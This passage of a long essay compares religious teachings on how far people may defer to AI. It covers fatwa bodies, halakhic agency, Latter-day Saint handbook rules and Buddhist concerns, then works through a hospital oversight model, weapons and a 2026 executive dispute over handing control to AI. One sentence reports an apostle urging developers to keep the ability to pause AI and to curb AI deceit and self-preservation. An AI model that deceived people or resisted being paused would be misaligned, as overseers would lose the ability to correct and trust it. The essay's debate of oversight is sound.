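Official fatwa bodies have publicly taken a similar position. Dar al-Ifta, Egypt's state fatwa authority, hosted a conference on training muftis for the age of AI on 12 and 13 August 2025, with delegations from more than eighty countries. In Ahram Online's *Religious guidance in the age of artificial intelligence*, Egypt's Grand Mufti says the aim is to "harmoniously integrate artificial intelligence within the noble practice of issuing fatwas". Sharjah24 (2025) reported that Egyptian and Emirati officials met during the conference to discuss using AI to deliver accurate fatwas.

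*Egypt’s Grand Mufti Announces the Recommendations of the 10th International Fatwa Conference* (Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta, 2025) reports the conference's closing statement, which has sixteen recommendations. The participants want muftis to study AI as well as Islamic law, and scholars to build applications that give access to reliable sources, with specialists leading any *ijtihad*. They also call for AI tools that serve "moderate fatwa" in many languages, and for campaigns that warn the public against seeking religious answers from unreviewed AI applications and direct people to accredited institutions instead.

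The participants thus distinguish between reviewed and unreviewed systems more than between people and machines. This is practical, because an institution can test an application, correct it and answer for its mistakes. But it also favours the institutions that drafted the recommendations. The recommendations describe official fatwa bodies as a "fortified shield" against erroneous fatwas, and Dar al-Ifta belongs to a state whose president was the conference's patron. A Sunni Muslim may ordinarily choose among muftis, including ones the government dislikes. If the official chatbot became the only one that people trusted, that choice would matter less, and an official body would decide what counted as moderate.

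The statement doesn't specify what review involves. A mufti could approve every answer before anyone sees it, in which case AI would only be helping him. Or an institution could test the application once, check a sample of answers each month and otherwise let it reply unsupervised, which would be delegation with human oversight. The participants want correct fatwas available in many languages and without delay, which seems difficult if a mufti has to read each one first.

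## Jewish, Orthodox, Latter-day Saint, Buddhist and Sikh positions

Jewish law, like Islamic law, has had rules for centuries about who may act for another person and who pays when something goes wrong. No single body can apply these rules to AI on behalf of all Jews, but the Conservative movement, which stands between Orthodox and Reform Judaism, has an official ruling. On 19 June 2019, its Committee on Jewish Law and Standards approved Rabbi Daniel Nevins's responsum, *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*, by 18 votes to 0 (Nevins, 2019). The committee's rulings guide the movement's rabbis, but each rabbi decides for his or her own congregation.

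### A monkey, a courtyard and a self-driving car

The Talmud, the main collection of rabbinic law and debate, treats a person's agent as legally equivalent to that person, but an agent for a religious act normally has to share the duty in question. The rabbis discussed a man who has a monkey carry food to a distant spot to extend the area where he may walk on the Sabbath. This works only if another person receives the food, in which case the monkey has merely moved it. Later jurists called this kind of carrying "the act of a monkey" and used the idea to let a courier carry a bill of divorce to a second agent, who delivers it to the wife.

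Nevins infers that a machine may do the middle part of a religious act if a person with the duty to perform it begins and completes it. A robot may bring an immobile man his prayer shawl, but it can't pray for him. Nevins applies the same rule to supporting the poor. However, the rule concerns who performs an act more than who makes the decisions behind it. A synagogue treasurer who paid out charity according to a software ranking would begin and complete the act himself, but would still defer to the software about who should receive the money.

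Responsibility for wrongdoing works differently. When an agent steals on someone's instructions, the agent is normally liable and the sender is not, because the agent should have obeyed God instead. Under rabbinic law a courtyard can also acquire objects for its owner, so the rabbis asked whether an owner escapes liability when his courtyard "takes" something that isn't his. Ravina said the sender escapes liability only if the agent is subject to the law, and Rav Sama said he escapes only if the agent could have refused. A courtyard meets neither condition, so its owner is liable. Nevins concludes that AI doesn't meet them either, so liability stays with "the person, not the machine".

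In 2019, Nevins wrote that machines could not refuse orders within their operating limits. Chatbots now decline many requests, which makes Rav Sama's condition harder to apply. One could reply that developers trained them to decline, so their refusals are closer to a mechanical limit than to an act of conscience. But the Talmud's editor treats the Talmud's two explanations as compatible, and on Nevins's reading an agent must be able both to resist and to bear the consequences, and a chatbot can't do the second even if it can refuse. Nevins later acknowledged, in New Jersey Jewish News' *Thinking about AI*, that large language models had surprised even people who had studied the subject for years.

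It is less clear which person is liable. Nevins thinks designers, manufacturers, sellers and users must share liability in some way. He also discusses a 2018 article in which Rabbis Yosef Sprung and Yisrael Meir Malka compare a self-driving car to a pack donkey. A farmer controls the ox that pulls his plough, so the ploughing counts as his own work, but a laden donkey walks largely of its own accord. The rabbis conclude that users should not have to pay for freak accidents they could not have anticipated.

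On this view, the more independently a machine acts, the less responsible its user is for what it does. Nevins finds the legal analysis excellent but too narrow. He quotes Rabbi Aharon Lichtenstein's warning that a brilliant thief could commit a perfect crime by acting indirectly, and suggests being lenient about ritual and strict about harm to other people. The aim is sensible, but he doesn't work out a rule that would achieve it.

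### Life-and-death decisions

The responsum's final ruling is that only humans have "the right and the responsibility" to make life-and-death decisions, and that they must authorise lethal actions in transport, medicine and war. The word "right" suggests an argument about who is entitled to decide. Nevins bases this entitlement on human experience, arguing that a moral agent has a body, knows that it will die and can feel guilt.

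Yet Nevins also proposes rules for a car in an unavoidable crash, when no human has time to authorise anything. He starts from a Talmudic case about two travellers who have only enough water for one to survive. Ben Petora taught that they should share it and die together, while Rabbi Akiva taught that the one holding the water may drink it because his own life comes first. Following Akiva, Nevins would have the car try to avoid danger to everyone, then sacrifice property to protect people, and favour its occupants only if it can't avoid a risk of death.

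People would choose these rules in advance but delegate the decision in each individual case to the car. Nevins allows this by requiring the system to consult a human unless the delay would endanger life. He does not extend the exception to weapons that target people, although he notes strategists' view that waiting for a human puts an army at a disadvantage.

### The Sabbath and communal practice

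Nevins rules that Jews should not ask smart machines to begin or complete forbidden work on the Sabbath, except for reasons such as illness, human dignity or the needs of a commandment. They may arrange such work beforehand if it doesn't undermine the day. Some might argue that a voice command to order food, cook or summon a car is too indirect to count as forbidden work. Nevins answers with the medieval commentator Nahmanides, who imagined a town where people avoid every technical violation on a holy day and still load donkeys, weigh fruit and keep the shops open.

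Some forms of human oversight follow the letter of a rule without serving its purpose, as in Nahmanides' town. An official who confirms three hundred automated benefit refusals a day is one example.

Richardson reports David Zvi Kalman's view that decentralised authority and voluntary norms have helped Jewish communities write local policies that adapt to new technology while preserving their values. Under Sabbath rules, for example, a community can agree to put its devices away for a day without settling whether machines understand anything. In a later lecture reported by The Jewish Chronicle, Nevins described the Sabbath as a release from phones and screens that leaves time for relationships. It may also give people regular practice in managing without a machine's advice, but Sabbath rules don't cover how far a doctor should trust a scan on other days.

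### Orthodox rabbis, from daily use to bans

Orthodox Jews have many individual rulings on AI but no common one. In an answer to a reader, Mann (2026) describes what he calls a broad consensus among the rabbis of communities where people already use AI. He distinguishes information about Jewish law from *p'sak*, a ruling. Where the law is clear and someone has forgotten a detail, he expects people to trust a future AI, as they have always asked a more knowledgeable acquaintance. In the version on Yeshiva.co, he requires a ruling for new questions and for dilemmas with conflicting factors or personal sensitivities.

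Mann therefore accepts some deference, whereas the Islamic scholar Kutty wants people to verify what AI tells them. But the questioner has to recognise which kind of question she has. For example, a woman who asks how to warm food on the Sabbath may not realise that her father's dementia changes the answer.

Rabbi Aharon Harel, who heads an Israeli yeshiva (a school for Talmudic study), uses AI almost daily but warns against treating it as an authority on Jewish law, according to Amar's *ChatGPT and the Shulchan Aruch* (2026). He says in NEWSru.co.il's *Может ли нейросеть заменить раввина?* (2026) that a ruling depends on the rabbi's personal and spiritual qualities as well as on texts and logic. The makers of HalachaBench, a project that gave AI a rabbinical exam, instead emphasize dialogue with the community and the questioner's circumstances, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Авторы проекта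 HalachaBench рассказали о том, как ИИ проходил экзамен на раввина* (2026). Muslim jurists give very similar reasons for preferring a mufti to AI.

Rabbi Michael Abraham disagrees with this approach. In *On Technological Phobias and AI Rulings*, he argues that if software becomes expert enough, no principle rules out relying on it to decide Jewish law. He makes an exception for bodies with formal authority, such as the Sanhedrin, the supreme court of ancient Judaism. In *And you shall be like God, knowing good and evil*, he attributes most of the dread of machine decisions to a phobia of losing human sovereignty. He may be right about many people's motives, but there can also be good reasons to want people to stay in charge.

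Some leaders of the Haredim, or strictly Orthodox Jews, object to any use of chatbots. Sapir recounts that twenty-five prominent Haredi rabbis banned chatbots in June 2023 because they considered the answers rife with heresy. The Skver Hasidim, a Haredi group, called AI a "window into heresy", and NEWSru.co.il's *В хасидских общинах США ведется дискуссия о допустимости использования ИИ* (2026) reported in August that Hasidic communities in the United States were still debating whether using AI is permissible. The objection applies to reliance as much as to deference, because a user who rejects a heretical answer has still read it. A filtered chatbot might satisfy these rabbis, but it would do less to address the wider worry that AI threatens the whole social fabric, which *The Jewish Case Against AI* (Byron, 2026) finds among both Haredi rabbis and the secular left.

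A milder concern is that AI will replace study with a partner (*chavruta*). The London School of Jewish Studies held a mock trial of ChatGPT in 2026 to debate this. Rocker (2026) explains in *Helping hand or bad tutor?* that Jewish tradition values such study as spiritually transformative, and that the sages taught that God is present when two people discuss Torah. A student who gets a correct answer from a chatbot would still miss this experience.

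### Eastern Orthodoxy

No office speaks for all the Orthodox churches, and this is one scholar's account. Elizabeta Kitanovic, a professor of Orthodox theology in Brussels whom Richardson consulted, starts from the view that a person can be fully understood only in relation to God, other people and moral responsibility. On this view, freedom is the capacity to move towards the good in communion with God and others.

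Kitanovic argues that AI cannot bear responsibility for decisions that affect human life because it has no freedom, moral awareness or capacity to repent. She says it may assist people who make decisions but must never replace them, and that treating it as a moral or spiritual authority is a form of idolatry. Most of this is close to Catholic and evangelical teaching, but her mention of repentance is less common. If software wrongly turns a patient away, a hospital can correct the software, but any remorse the patient is owed has to come from a person.

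Kitanovic's rule is stricter than the Vatican's, which advises only caution about many social and economic decisions. Taken literally, her rule seems too strict, because an implanted defibrillator has to decide within seconds whether to shock a patient's heart and can't wait for a doctor. She would probably accept an exception like the one Nevins makes for dangerous delays.

### Latter-day Saints

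The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints has a central leadership that issues official texts. In March 2024 Gerrit Gong, one of its apostles, introduced rules for church employees. Under the church's *Principles for Church Use of Artificial Intelligence*, AI is to "support and not supplant" the connection between God and his children, people must know when they are dealing with AI, and staff must regularly test its output. At a summit in Athens in 2026, leaders of other faiths admired this clarity but doubted that they could copy it. Deseret News (2026) quotes Doran Katz of the Jewish educational institution Tikvah as saying that "no centralization like that can be expected in Israel or Judaism".

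The Latter-day Saint guidance for ordinary members appeared in the General Handbook on 16 December 2025. The church's *Church Handbook Offers Enduring Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes its central claim, that AI "cannot replace the gift of divine inspiration" or the work a person must do to receive it. Members may use AI for research, editing and translation but should verify its output, according to the full text on the unofficial site LDS365. The church also asks users of its AI search tool for the handbook to check answers against the linked passages, according to Church News (2025).

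The handbook also tells leaders not to rely on AI to advise members on medical, financial, legal or other sensitive matters, and suggests competent professionals instead. The rule probably reflects the limits of the leaders as well as the software, since a lay leader may be unable to judge a chatbot's legal advice.

The appeal to inspiration would apply even if AI made no mistakes. Latter-day Saints believe that members can receive personal revelation through the Holy Ghost, including while preparing a talk for a Sunday service. In November 2025 Gong asked speakers at the church's general conference not to use AI for first drafts or final versions, so that listeners could be confident the messages were divinely inspired (Deseret News, 2025). If asked why God could not inspire someone who starts from a machine's draft, the church would answer that the speaker has skipped the work that invites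 inspiration. But a member who uses AI for "research" could skip much of the same work and stay within the rules.

Another apostle, David Bednar, made a broader argument in a talk to young adults, reported in the church's *An Apostolic Invitation* (2024). He said the purpose of life on earth is to see what people will choose and become, and warned that AI "will treat you as an object to be acted upon, if you let it". On Bednar's view, a young man who asks a chatbot whether to take a job far from home and simply follows its answer fails to do part of what he was born to do, even if the advice is excellent and the job turns out well.

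Bednar's argument resembles Pope Leo's comparison with the buried talents, but Bednar sees the ability to choose as the reason for human life, not only as a gift to be used. His argument can't rule out all deference, since Latter-day Saints are also expected to follow their prophets. They would reply that prophets speak for God and that members can pray to confirm what they hear. Their objection to a chatbot is then partly that God has not authorised it. LDS365 (2026) reported a video in which Gong similarly said that AI can answer questions but not prayers.

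Gong asks for human oversight of AI as well as self-restraint by users. In Athens, he said that people, "and not any technology", must take responsibility for the future, and he wanted developers to preserve the human ability to pause AI and to reduce its tendencies towards deceit and self-preservation (the church's *With a Moral Compass AI Could Offer the Gift of Possibility*, 2026).

### Buddhist, Sikh and Hindu views

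Buddhism has no central authority, and the views below come from a gathering and from scholars. In October 2025 the Dalai Lama, the best-known leader of Tibetan Buddhism, convened more than 120 academics, scientists and policymakers for a dialogue called "Minds, Artificial Intelligence, and Ethics". Richardson says it aimed to bring contemplative study into AI and ensure that compassion guides science. The dialogue was not a ruling, and the Dalai Lama does not speak for Buddhists of other schools.

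Buddhist critics, whom Richardson associates with Western-influenced perspectives, fear that AI amplifies greed and ignorance. Buddhism teaches that craving and ignorance keep people suffering. A man who opens a chatbot forty times a day for reassurance may get sound advice every time and still grow less able to live with doubt. Better answers or clearer liability would not solve his problem, because it comes from the habit's effect on his mind. According to Richardson, Buddhists across traditions worry about freedom of attention and about AI conditioning how children think.

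Other Buddhists, mainly in Asia, see people and machines as developing together, and some welcome robot monks. The two groups may disagree less than they seem to, because they have different machines in mind. A robot that recites scripture in a temple is much less likely to feed craving than an app whose owner earns more the longer people use it. Many Buddhists also doubt that machines could be conscious, and consciousness is central to their idea of liberation. A Buddhist could therefore accept a robot's help with the teachings without believing that the robot seeks liberation too.

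In a well-known discourse, the Buddha tells the people of a town, the Kalamas, not to accept a teaching merely because of tradition or respect for a teacher, but to see for themselves whether it leads to harm or benefit. This advice would count equally against taking the word of a chatbot or a monk, though some Buddhist traditions place great weight on devotion to one's teacher.

Sikhs have no single official statement on AI. Richardson relies on the scholar Jasjit Singh, who argues that tools are acceptable when they lead people towards good outcomes and strengthen communal harmony. Sikh perspectives also stress *seva*, service without expectation of reward. A Sikh temple could presumably use software to plan its free kitchen if that fed more people. This test depends on the intention and the result, and does not settle whether a person has to make the decision.

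Neither the Rome Call nor the declaration of India's 2026 AI summit is good evidence of a Hindu position on trusting machines. Hindu representatives signed the Rome Call, according to Catholic News Service's *Pope asks world's religions to push for ethical AI development* (2024). The declaration draws on Hindu principles of welfare and universal happiness, but it came from an intergovernmental summit.

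### Which arguments are new

Judaism's clearest addition is regular abstention from AI on the Sabbath, which applies even to people who like the technology. The nearest parallel in the Islamic material, Yaqub Chaudhary's right to refuse AI, protects people who object to it. The rabbinic law of agency adds less, since the jurists in Doha also kept responsibility with people by comparing AI to an animal and denying it legal capacity.

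Latter-day Saints add an official rule that protects a person's own search for revelation. The evangelical Jessie Cruickshank raised a related point about missionaries and the Holy Spirit, but the main evangelical statements do not develop it. The Orthodox concern with repentance adds a little to the argument from accountability, and the Sikh emphasis on service and good outcomes adds no separate argument about deference.

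The Buddhist argument about craving is also new, though it has the least support in formal texts. Pope Leo also worries about how chatbots affect people's emotions, but he concentrates on how the systems influence users, while the Buddhist critics start from users' own desires. In their view, a more accurate machine could make the problem worse because people would find it harder to stop using.

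## Would more accurate machines deserve deference?

The Buddhist critics of AI think more accurate machines could do more harm, because people would find them harder to stop using. Other religious bodies face the more direct objection that if a machine makes fewer mistakes than people do, refusing to defer to it means accepting more mistakes and the harm they cause.

### The argument from ability in late 2026

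The argument from ability is much weaker now where people can check the answers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled experiments from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. In experiments that also tested the AI alone, it did significantly better than people on decision tasks and about as well on creative ones. Ball (2026), in *The Silent Consensus*, describes how AI systems found critical security flaws in core internet infrastructure that autumn. Dean Ball heads strategic futures at the AI company OpenAI but was giving his own views.

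The Vatican's claim that AI cannot currently replicate moral discernment is hard to confirm or refute. Experts can check whether a security flaw exists, and a later biopsy can show whether a shadow on a scan was a tumour, but no comparable test can show whether a family should stop a dying man's treatment. Researchers can compare a machine's advice with what experienced doctors or chaplains would say, but a critic can reply that agreeing with experts is not the same as discernment. The Vatican's claim also gives no reason to withhold deference on the many questions whose answers can be checked.

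Even on those questions, a program with a low average error rate can cause problems when many institutions use it. Ten hospitals that share one program will all make the same mistakes, perhaps always about the same kind of patient, whereas tired doctors at ten hospitals would make different ones.

### The case for deferring

In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reports the strongest version of the objection, which she attributes to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and others. In their view, once AI has proved better than people at curing diseases or averting disasters, keeping people in control makes no sense and may even be wrong. For example, supporters argue that if statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, or not at all.

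This argument doesn't require machines to understand anything or to be moral agents. A drunk driver's conscience doesn't help the pedestrian he runs over. A similar argument can be made about fairness. If two officials treat the same application differently because one of them is tired or dislikes the applicant's surname, a more consistent program would be fairer to applicants even if it didn't understand fairness. The people who insist on a human decision are also often not the ones who bear its consequences.

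### A hospital with 1,000 patients

A common compromise is to have a person review the machine's decisions. Suppose a hospital has to decide which of 1,000 patients with chest pain to admit (all figures are invented). Doctors working alone get 100 of the decisions wrong, and a machine working alone gets 60 wrong. A doctor then reviews all the machine's answers. She corrects 30 per cent of its 60 errors, which removes 18, but she also wrongly overturns 3 per cent of its 940 right answers, which adds about 28. That leaves about 70 errors, fewer than the doctors made alone but more than the machine made alone.

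The doctor isn't careless, since she leaves 97 per cent of the right answers alone. Her difficulty is that there are so many more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix. If the machine errs in a share *e* of cases, and she corrects a share *c* of its errors and overturns a share *w* of its right answers, her review reduces the total only when

*c* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*).

With these figures, she would have to correct more than 47 per cent of the machine's errors, or overturn fewer than 1.9 per cent of its right answers, to improve on the machine alone. If the machine improved to 10 errors in 1,000 and she still corrected 30 per cent of them, she would have to overturn fewer than 0.3 per cent of its right answers. The reviewer must therefore improve as the machine does, or the hospital would make fewer errors without one.

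Which cases she reviews also matters. Suppose the machine flags the 200 cases it rates with the lowest confidence, and these contain 40 of its 60 errors. If she reviews only those, she corrects 12 errors and adds about 5.

| Who decides | Errors in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 100 |
| Machine, with a doctor reviewing every case | about 70 |
| Machine alone | 60 |
| Machine, with a doctor reviewing the 200 least certain cases | about 53 |

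The last arrangement gives the best results, but no human decides the other 800 cases. It is delegation with human oversight, and the Vatican's rule on treatment decisions seems to forbid it.

### What the ten extra errors buy

A hospital that has a doctor review everything accepts about ten more errors than the machine would make alone. By the argument from ability, those errors bring no benefit, so someone who withholds deference because machines judge badly should want this doctor to stop. That person could still defend the review as a safeguard, because the machine may fail badly on some kind of patient among the next thousand, and doctors who never decide may lose the skill to notice. Those are good reasons, but they rest on predictions that the hospital could test by feeding the machine unusual cases or having doctors decide a small sample unaided.

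The argument from accountability justifies accepting at most some of the ten errors that come with review. Review gives every patient a named doctor who answers for the decision. But *Antiqua et Nova* asks for someone accountable at each stage, and the hospital's board could answer for the machine without anyone checking each decision. On the evangelical view, people can't transfer their accountability to a machine, so they don't need to accept ten errors to keep it. The hospital could also review only the decisions that patients appeal, instead of all of them. Appeals are not much use here, though, because a patient wrongly sent home with a heart attack may die before she can make one.

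Only the argument from standing clearly gives a reason to accept the ten errors, which is that a person has then decided about each patient. Secular people accept similar trade-offs. Voters sometimes choose badly, but few of them would let a panel of experts choose instead. Ten is a small number, though, and *Antiqua et Nova* gives no limit, so it is unclear whether a hundred extra errors, or five hundred, would also be acceptable. Rabbi Nevins comes closer to setting a limit, because he lets a machine act without consulting a human when the delay would endanger life. If saving lives is a good enough reason to bypass a human who is too slow, it seems to be a reason to bypass one who is wrong too often as well. He might reply that a doctor who errs has still made a decision, whereas in an emergency there is no time for a human to make one.

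Pope Leo and the Latter-day Saint apostle David Bednar also want people to use their own minds because doing so helps them grow. That is a good reason to make decisions about one's own life, so a young man may reasonably risk a worse job to learn how to choose. But it would be wrong for a doctor to put ten of her patients at risk for her own growth. The Fiqh Academy's Resolution 258 might even favour letting the machine work alone, since it requires AI to bring benefit and prevent harm but doesn't require a person to decide.

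Some Catholics would object to adding up errors at all. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Religion and Foreign Policy Webinar* (2026), the bioethicist Michael Baggot cited no. 117 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, where Leo warns that the pressure to optimise can lead people to sacrifice concrete human beings. Baggot was thinking of companies that screen large numbers of embryos for traits such as height and IQ. The warning fits that case, but the ten extra patients in the hospital are concrete human beings too.

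### Do human reviewers add anything?

Real reviewers may do better or worse than the invented doctor, and researchers have studied many of them. Vaccaro and colleagues report results as *g*, the gap between two average scores in standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores usually spread). People working with AI beat people working alone by 0.53, a medium-sized gain, but did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. The hospital example has the same ranking, but the comparison is loose because many of these people worked alongside AI instead of reviewing its finished decisions.

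Whether pairing a person with a machine improves results depends on which was better to begin with. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which mostly covered older kinds of AI. Where the person was better than the machine, the pair outperformed both, with an effect size of 0.46. Where the machine was better, the pair did worse than the machine alone, with an effect size of 0.54. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people with AI 69 per cent and people alone 55 per cent. The participants were also bad at telling when to trust the AI.

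Doctors show the same pattern less starkly. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial from 2026 in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted the AI before or after forming their own opinion. The trial did not show that doctors using AI diagnosed better than AI alone.

Doctors can also defer for bad reasons. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions first unaided and then with a chatbot's advice, and their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They resisted wrong advice 92 per cent of the time when it came without a supporting citation, but only 35 per cent of the time when it came with one. Citations also made them more likely to accept good advice, so it was not foolish to give citations some weight. But the result is a problem for anyone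 who, like the Islamic scholar Kutty, makes verifiable sources the test of when to rely on AI, because a citation helps only if someone reads it, and seeing one seems to make people feel that they already have.

Other studies are more encouraging. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists made 5,264 readings with AI help. They went from a wrong diagnosis to a right one in 9.1 per cent of readings and lost accuracy in only 0.6 per cent. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked the paperwork in debt cases that courts decide without hearing from the debtor. With an AI assistant, they were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and more than a quarter faster. These results are good reasons to give people AI, but they aren't evidence that people with AI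 do better than AI alone, because both studies compare them only with people working unaided.

The evidence has other gaps. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled vary greatly, and only 171 of their 1,955 measurements include AI working alone. An AI pipeline also did most of the searching and data extraction, with small-scale human checks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most studies of oversight use artificial tasks and much of the remaining literature is purely conceptual. A volunteer reviewing forty cases in a laboratory may be more alert, or may care less, than an official in the third year of the job.

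*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how people who review every decision start rubber-stamping when the volume is high. It also describes an experiment in which seeing a score didn't make people's decisions more accurate, and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in them. Its remedies include requiring reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the machine's, asking them to give a reason whether they agree or disagree, and training them on cases where the machine is known to be wrong. The Southern Baptist researchers who told pastors to study a passage before consulting AI arrived at the first remedy independently.

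Better machines could help too, if their confidence indicated when they were likely to be wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), participants worked with AI systems that were all 66 per cent accurate but differed in how closely their confidence tracked their correctness. The more closely it did, the more often the person and machine together outperformed both the person alone and the machine alone. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI divided the work, though they warn that this is only an association.

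### Lethal force

Religious bodies insist on a human decision most firmly in war, but there is a case for deference there too. Machines don't panic, tire or take revenge, so they might follow the rules of war more consistently than frightened soldiers do.

In nos. 197 to 200 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo rejects the claim that machines could be more consistent moral judges than people. He writes in no. 198 that moral judgement "involves conscience, personal responsibility and the recognition of the other as a person", and concludes that it is "not permissible to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems". A background paper from the USCCB, the American bishops' conference, applies no. 198 to autonomous weapons.

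His other arguments also appeal to conscience and responsibility, but recognition concerns the victim. On this view, anyone who kills a human being must at least have recognised the victim as human. A machine that always told soldiers from civilians correctly would still fail this test, because it would only be sorting targets. But artillery crews who fire at map coordinates don't recognise the people they kill either, and neither do soldiers who lay mines. If the argument is sound, much of what armies already do is also wrong.

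Leo may well accept that, given what he writes about war in no. 192. Just war theory, which goes back to Augustine, sets conditions for starting and fighting a war. *In AI encyclical, Pope Leo moves church's needle on slavery, just war* quotes Leo's statement that people have used the theory too often to justify any kind of war and that it is "now outdated". Word on Fire's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’ and the Just War Theory* objects that the only authority he gives is a footnote to an encyclical by Pope Francis, who didn't properly explain the point either. The theologian Anna Rowlands thinks Leo "doesn't completely repudiate" the teaching but questions how people use it, especially now that technology makes war faster and more impersonal.

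This dispute affects how much accuracy counts. Just war theory forbids indiscriminate force, so a weapon that distinguishes better between soldiers and civilians is, other things being equal, a better weapon. An article in Christianity Today made this argument in 2018, when Google employees were protesting against military AI. It said that AI could make missiles and drones more precise and so prevent accidental killings of the innocent, and it also discussed keeping a human in the loop. If Leo thinks the whole theory is obsolete, Catholics lose their usual framework for valuing a more precise weapon. On Rowlands's reading, they probably keep it. The ban in no. 198 doesn't depend on which reading is right, since a Catholic who still holds just war theory can also believe that only a person may decide to kill.

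The 2019 evangelical statement stays closer to just war thinking. Its article on war accepts military AI but requires human oversight or review of lethal action. In a passage quoted in ERLC's *What just happened?*, the signatories deny that "human agency or moral culpability in war can be delegated to AI". "Review" could presumably happen after a strike, so an evangelical could let a more accurate machine do more, provided people stayed answerable for it. Leo's wording doesn't allow this, however accurate the machine becomes.

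As in the hospital, following his rule could mean that more people die. If a machine would have hit fewer civilians than the soldiers did, the additional civilians died because a human made the decision. Leo could say that autonomous weapons would also make wars easier to start, and so kill more people in the end. That may be true, but he would then be relying on a prediction about consequences as well as on conscience and recognition.

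His wording also leaves two practical problems. First, "otherwise irreversible" covers far more than weapons, since deporting someone or sending home a patient with chest pain can be irreversible too. Second, an officer who spends twenty seconds approving each target on a list is formally still making the decision himself, but the experiments on review suggest that he would mostly be deferring to the machine.

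### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, leaders of the main AI companies quarrelled in public over much the same question. The month before, OpenAI executive Dean Ball had given a lecture at Harvard about a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will increasingly take control of governments and companies. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he thought people shared this view because the outcome seemed inevitable to them, not because they thought it was good.

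On 25 November, Mills reported in Axios that a common view inside Anthropic went further, holding that humanity should hand some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. She relied on unnamed sources and Amodei's past remarks. In February, he had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He had also argued that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be needed to defend democracy if adversaries deployed them first. But Mills also quotes him as expecting that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they decide worse. In those cases, at least, he doesn't think greater accuracy is enough reason to defer to AI.

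Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he wanted AI to remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He compared the question with old arguments about autocracy, which would be wrong even if it were more efficient. This argument from standing doesn't mention God. He was more favourable to letting AI complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he called this "clearly desirable in many cases" and expected it to save many lives. Axios stood by its original report.

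Other executives defended human control in more general terms. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, opposed a "handover" of society, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman also proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They may have proposed this because they doubt that people would keep refusing to defer to something much cleverer than themselves.

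Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" without changing their products. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, agreed with him about the slogans. Everyone in this dispute sells AI and so had commercial reasons for what they said, and Anthropic had listed its shares only the week before. Still, the criticism applies to some religious statements, though the Christian and Jewish leaders who called in 2025 for AI to remain a tool at least attached a concrete demand about superintelligence.

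No religious body seems to have responded to the dispute by early December. The nearest thing to a religious response came from Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, who cited Genesis in an interview with Axios that week and argued that God gave dominion over the earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". The 2019 evangelical statement opens with the same argument.

Amodei and the evangelical signatories agree that AI should not govern, but he disagrees with the Vatican about medicine and war. He would let machines make some life-critical decisions once they do so better than people, while *Antiqua et Nova* forbids delegating treatment decisions to a machine, however accurate. Leo forbids the autonomous weapons that Amodei thinks democracies may come to need.

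### What evidence could change minds

Better trials could settle much of the argument from ability. The most useful ones would take place in ordinary hospitals and benefit offices, compare a machine alone, people alone and people reviewing the machine, and count the worst errors separately. Supporters of deferring should change their minds about review if reviewers prevented more deaths than they caused, while people who defend review on grounds of ability should give it up if reviewers kept adding errors even after good training. Researchers would need to repeat the trials because each new model changes both the machine's error rate and how much people trust it.

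Researchers could also study accountability directly by comparing how often people wronged by a machine and people wronged by a doctor or an official get an explanation, a correction or compensation. Human institutions may not do well in that comparison. If they do worse than machines, accountability would be a much weaker reason to demand a human decider.

Someone who believes that God reserved certain decisions for people would not hand them to a machine, however accurate it was. Evidence that machines have something like a conscience might trouble some Catholics, but it would trouble Southern Baptists less, because they don't base human status on capacities. Both groups should care about the studies of human review, however, because if most reviewers approve whatever the machine proposes, requiring a human signature does not produce the human decision they want. They would do better to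 demand that reviewers handle fewer cases and write down their own judgement before seeing the machine's answer.

The argument for handing government to machines has a similar limit, because a low error rate is not evidence that anyone has consented to a machine's rule. A citizen might believe that a superintelligent AI would set fairer taxes than her parliament does and still vote against letting it set them.

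## Can a machine hold religious authority?

Most religious bodies believe that at least some of their authority comes from God, so neither accuracy nor popular consent would be enough to give it to software. A Catholic parish can't vote a machine into the priesthood, for example, even though voters could in principle agree to let one set their taxes. But the case against a machine is much stronger for some of the things people seek from clergy than for others.

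### Confession, preaching and spiritual advice

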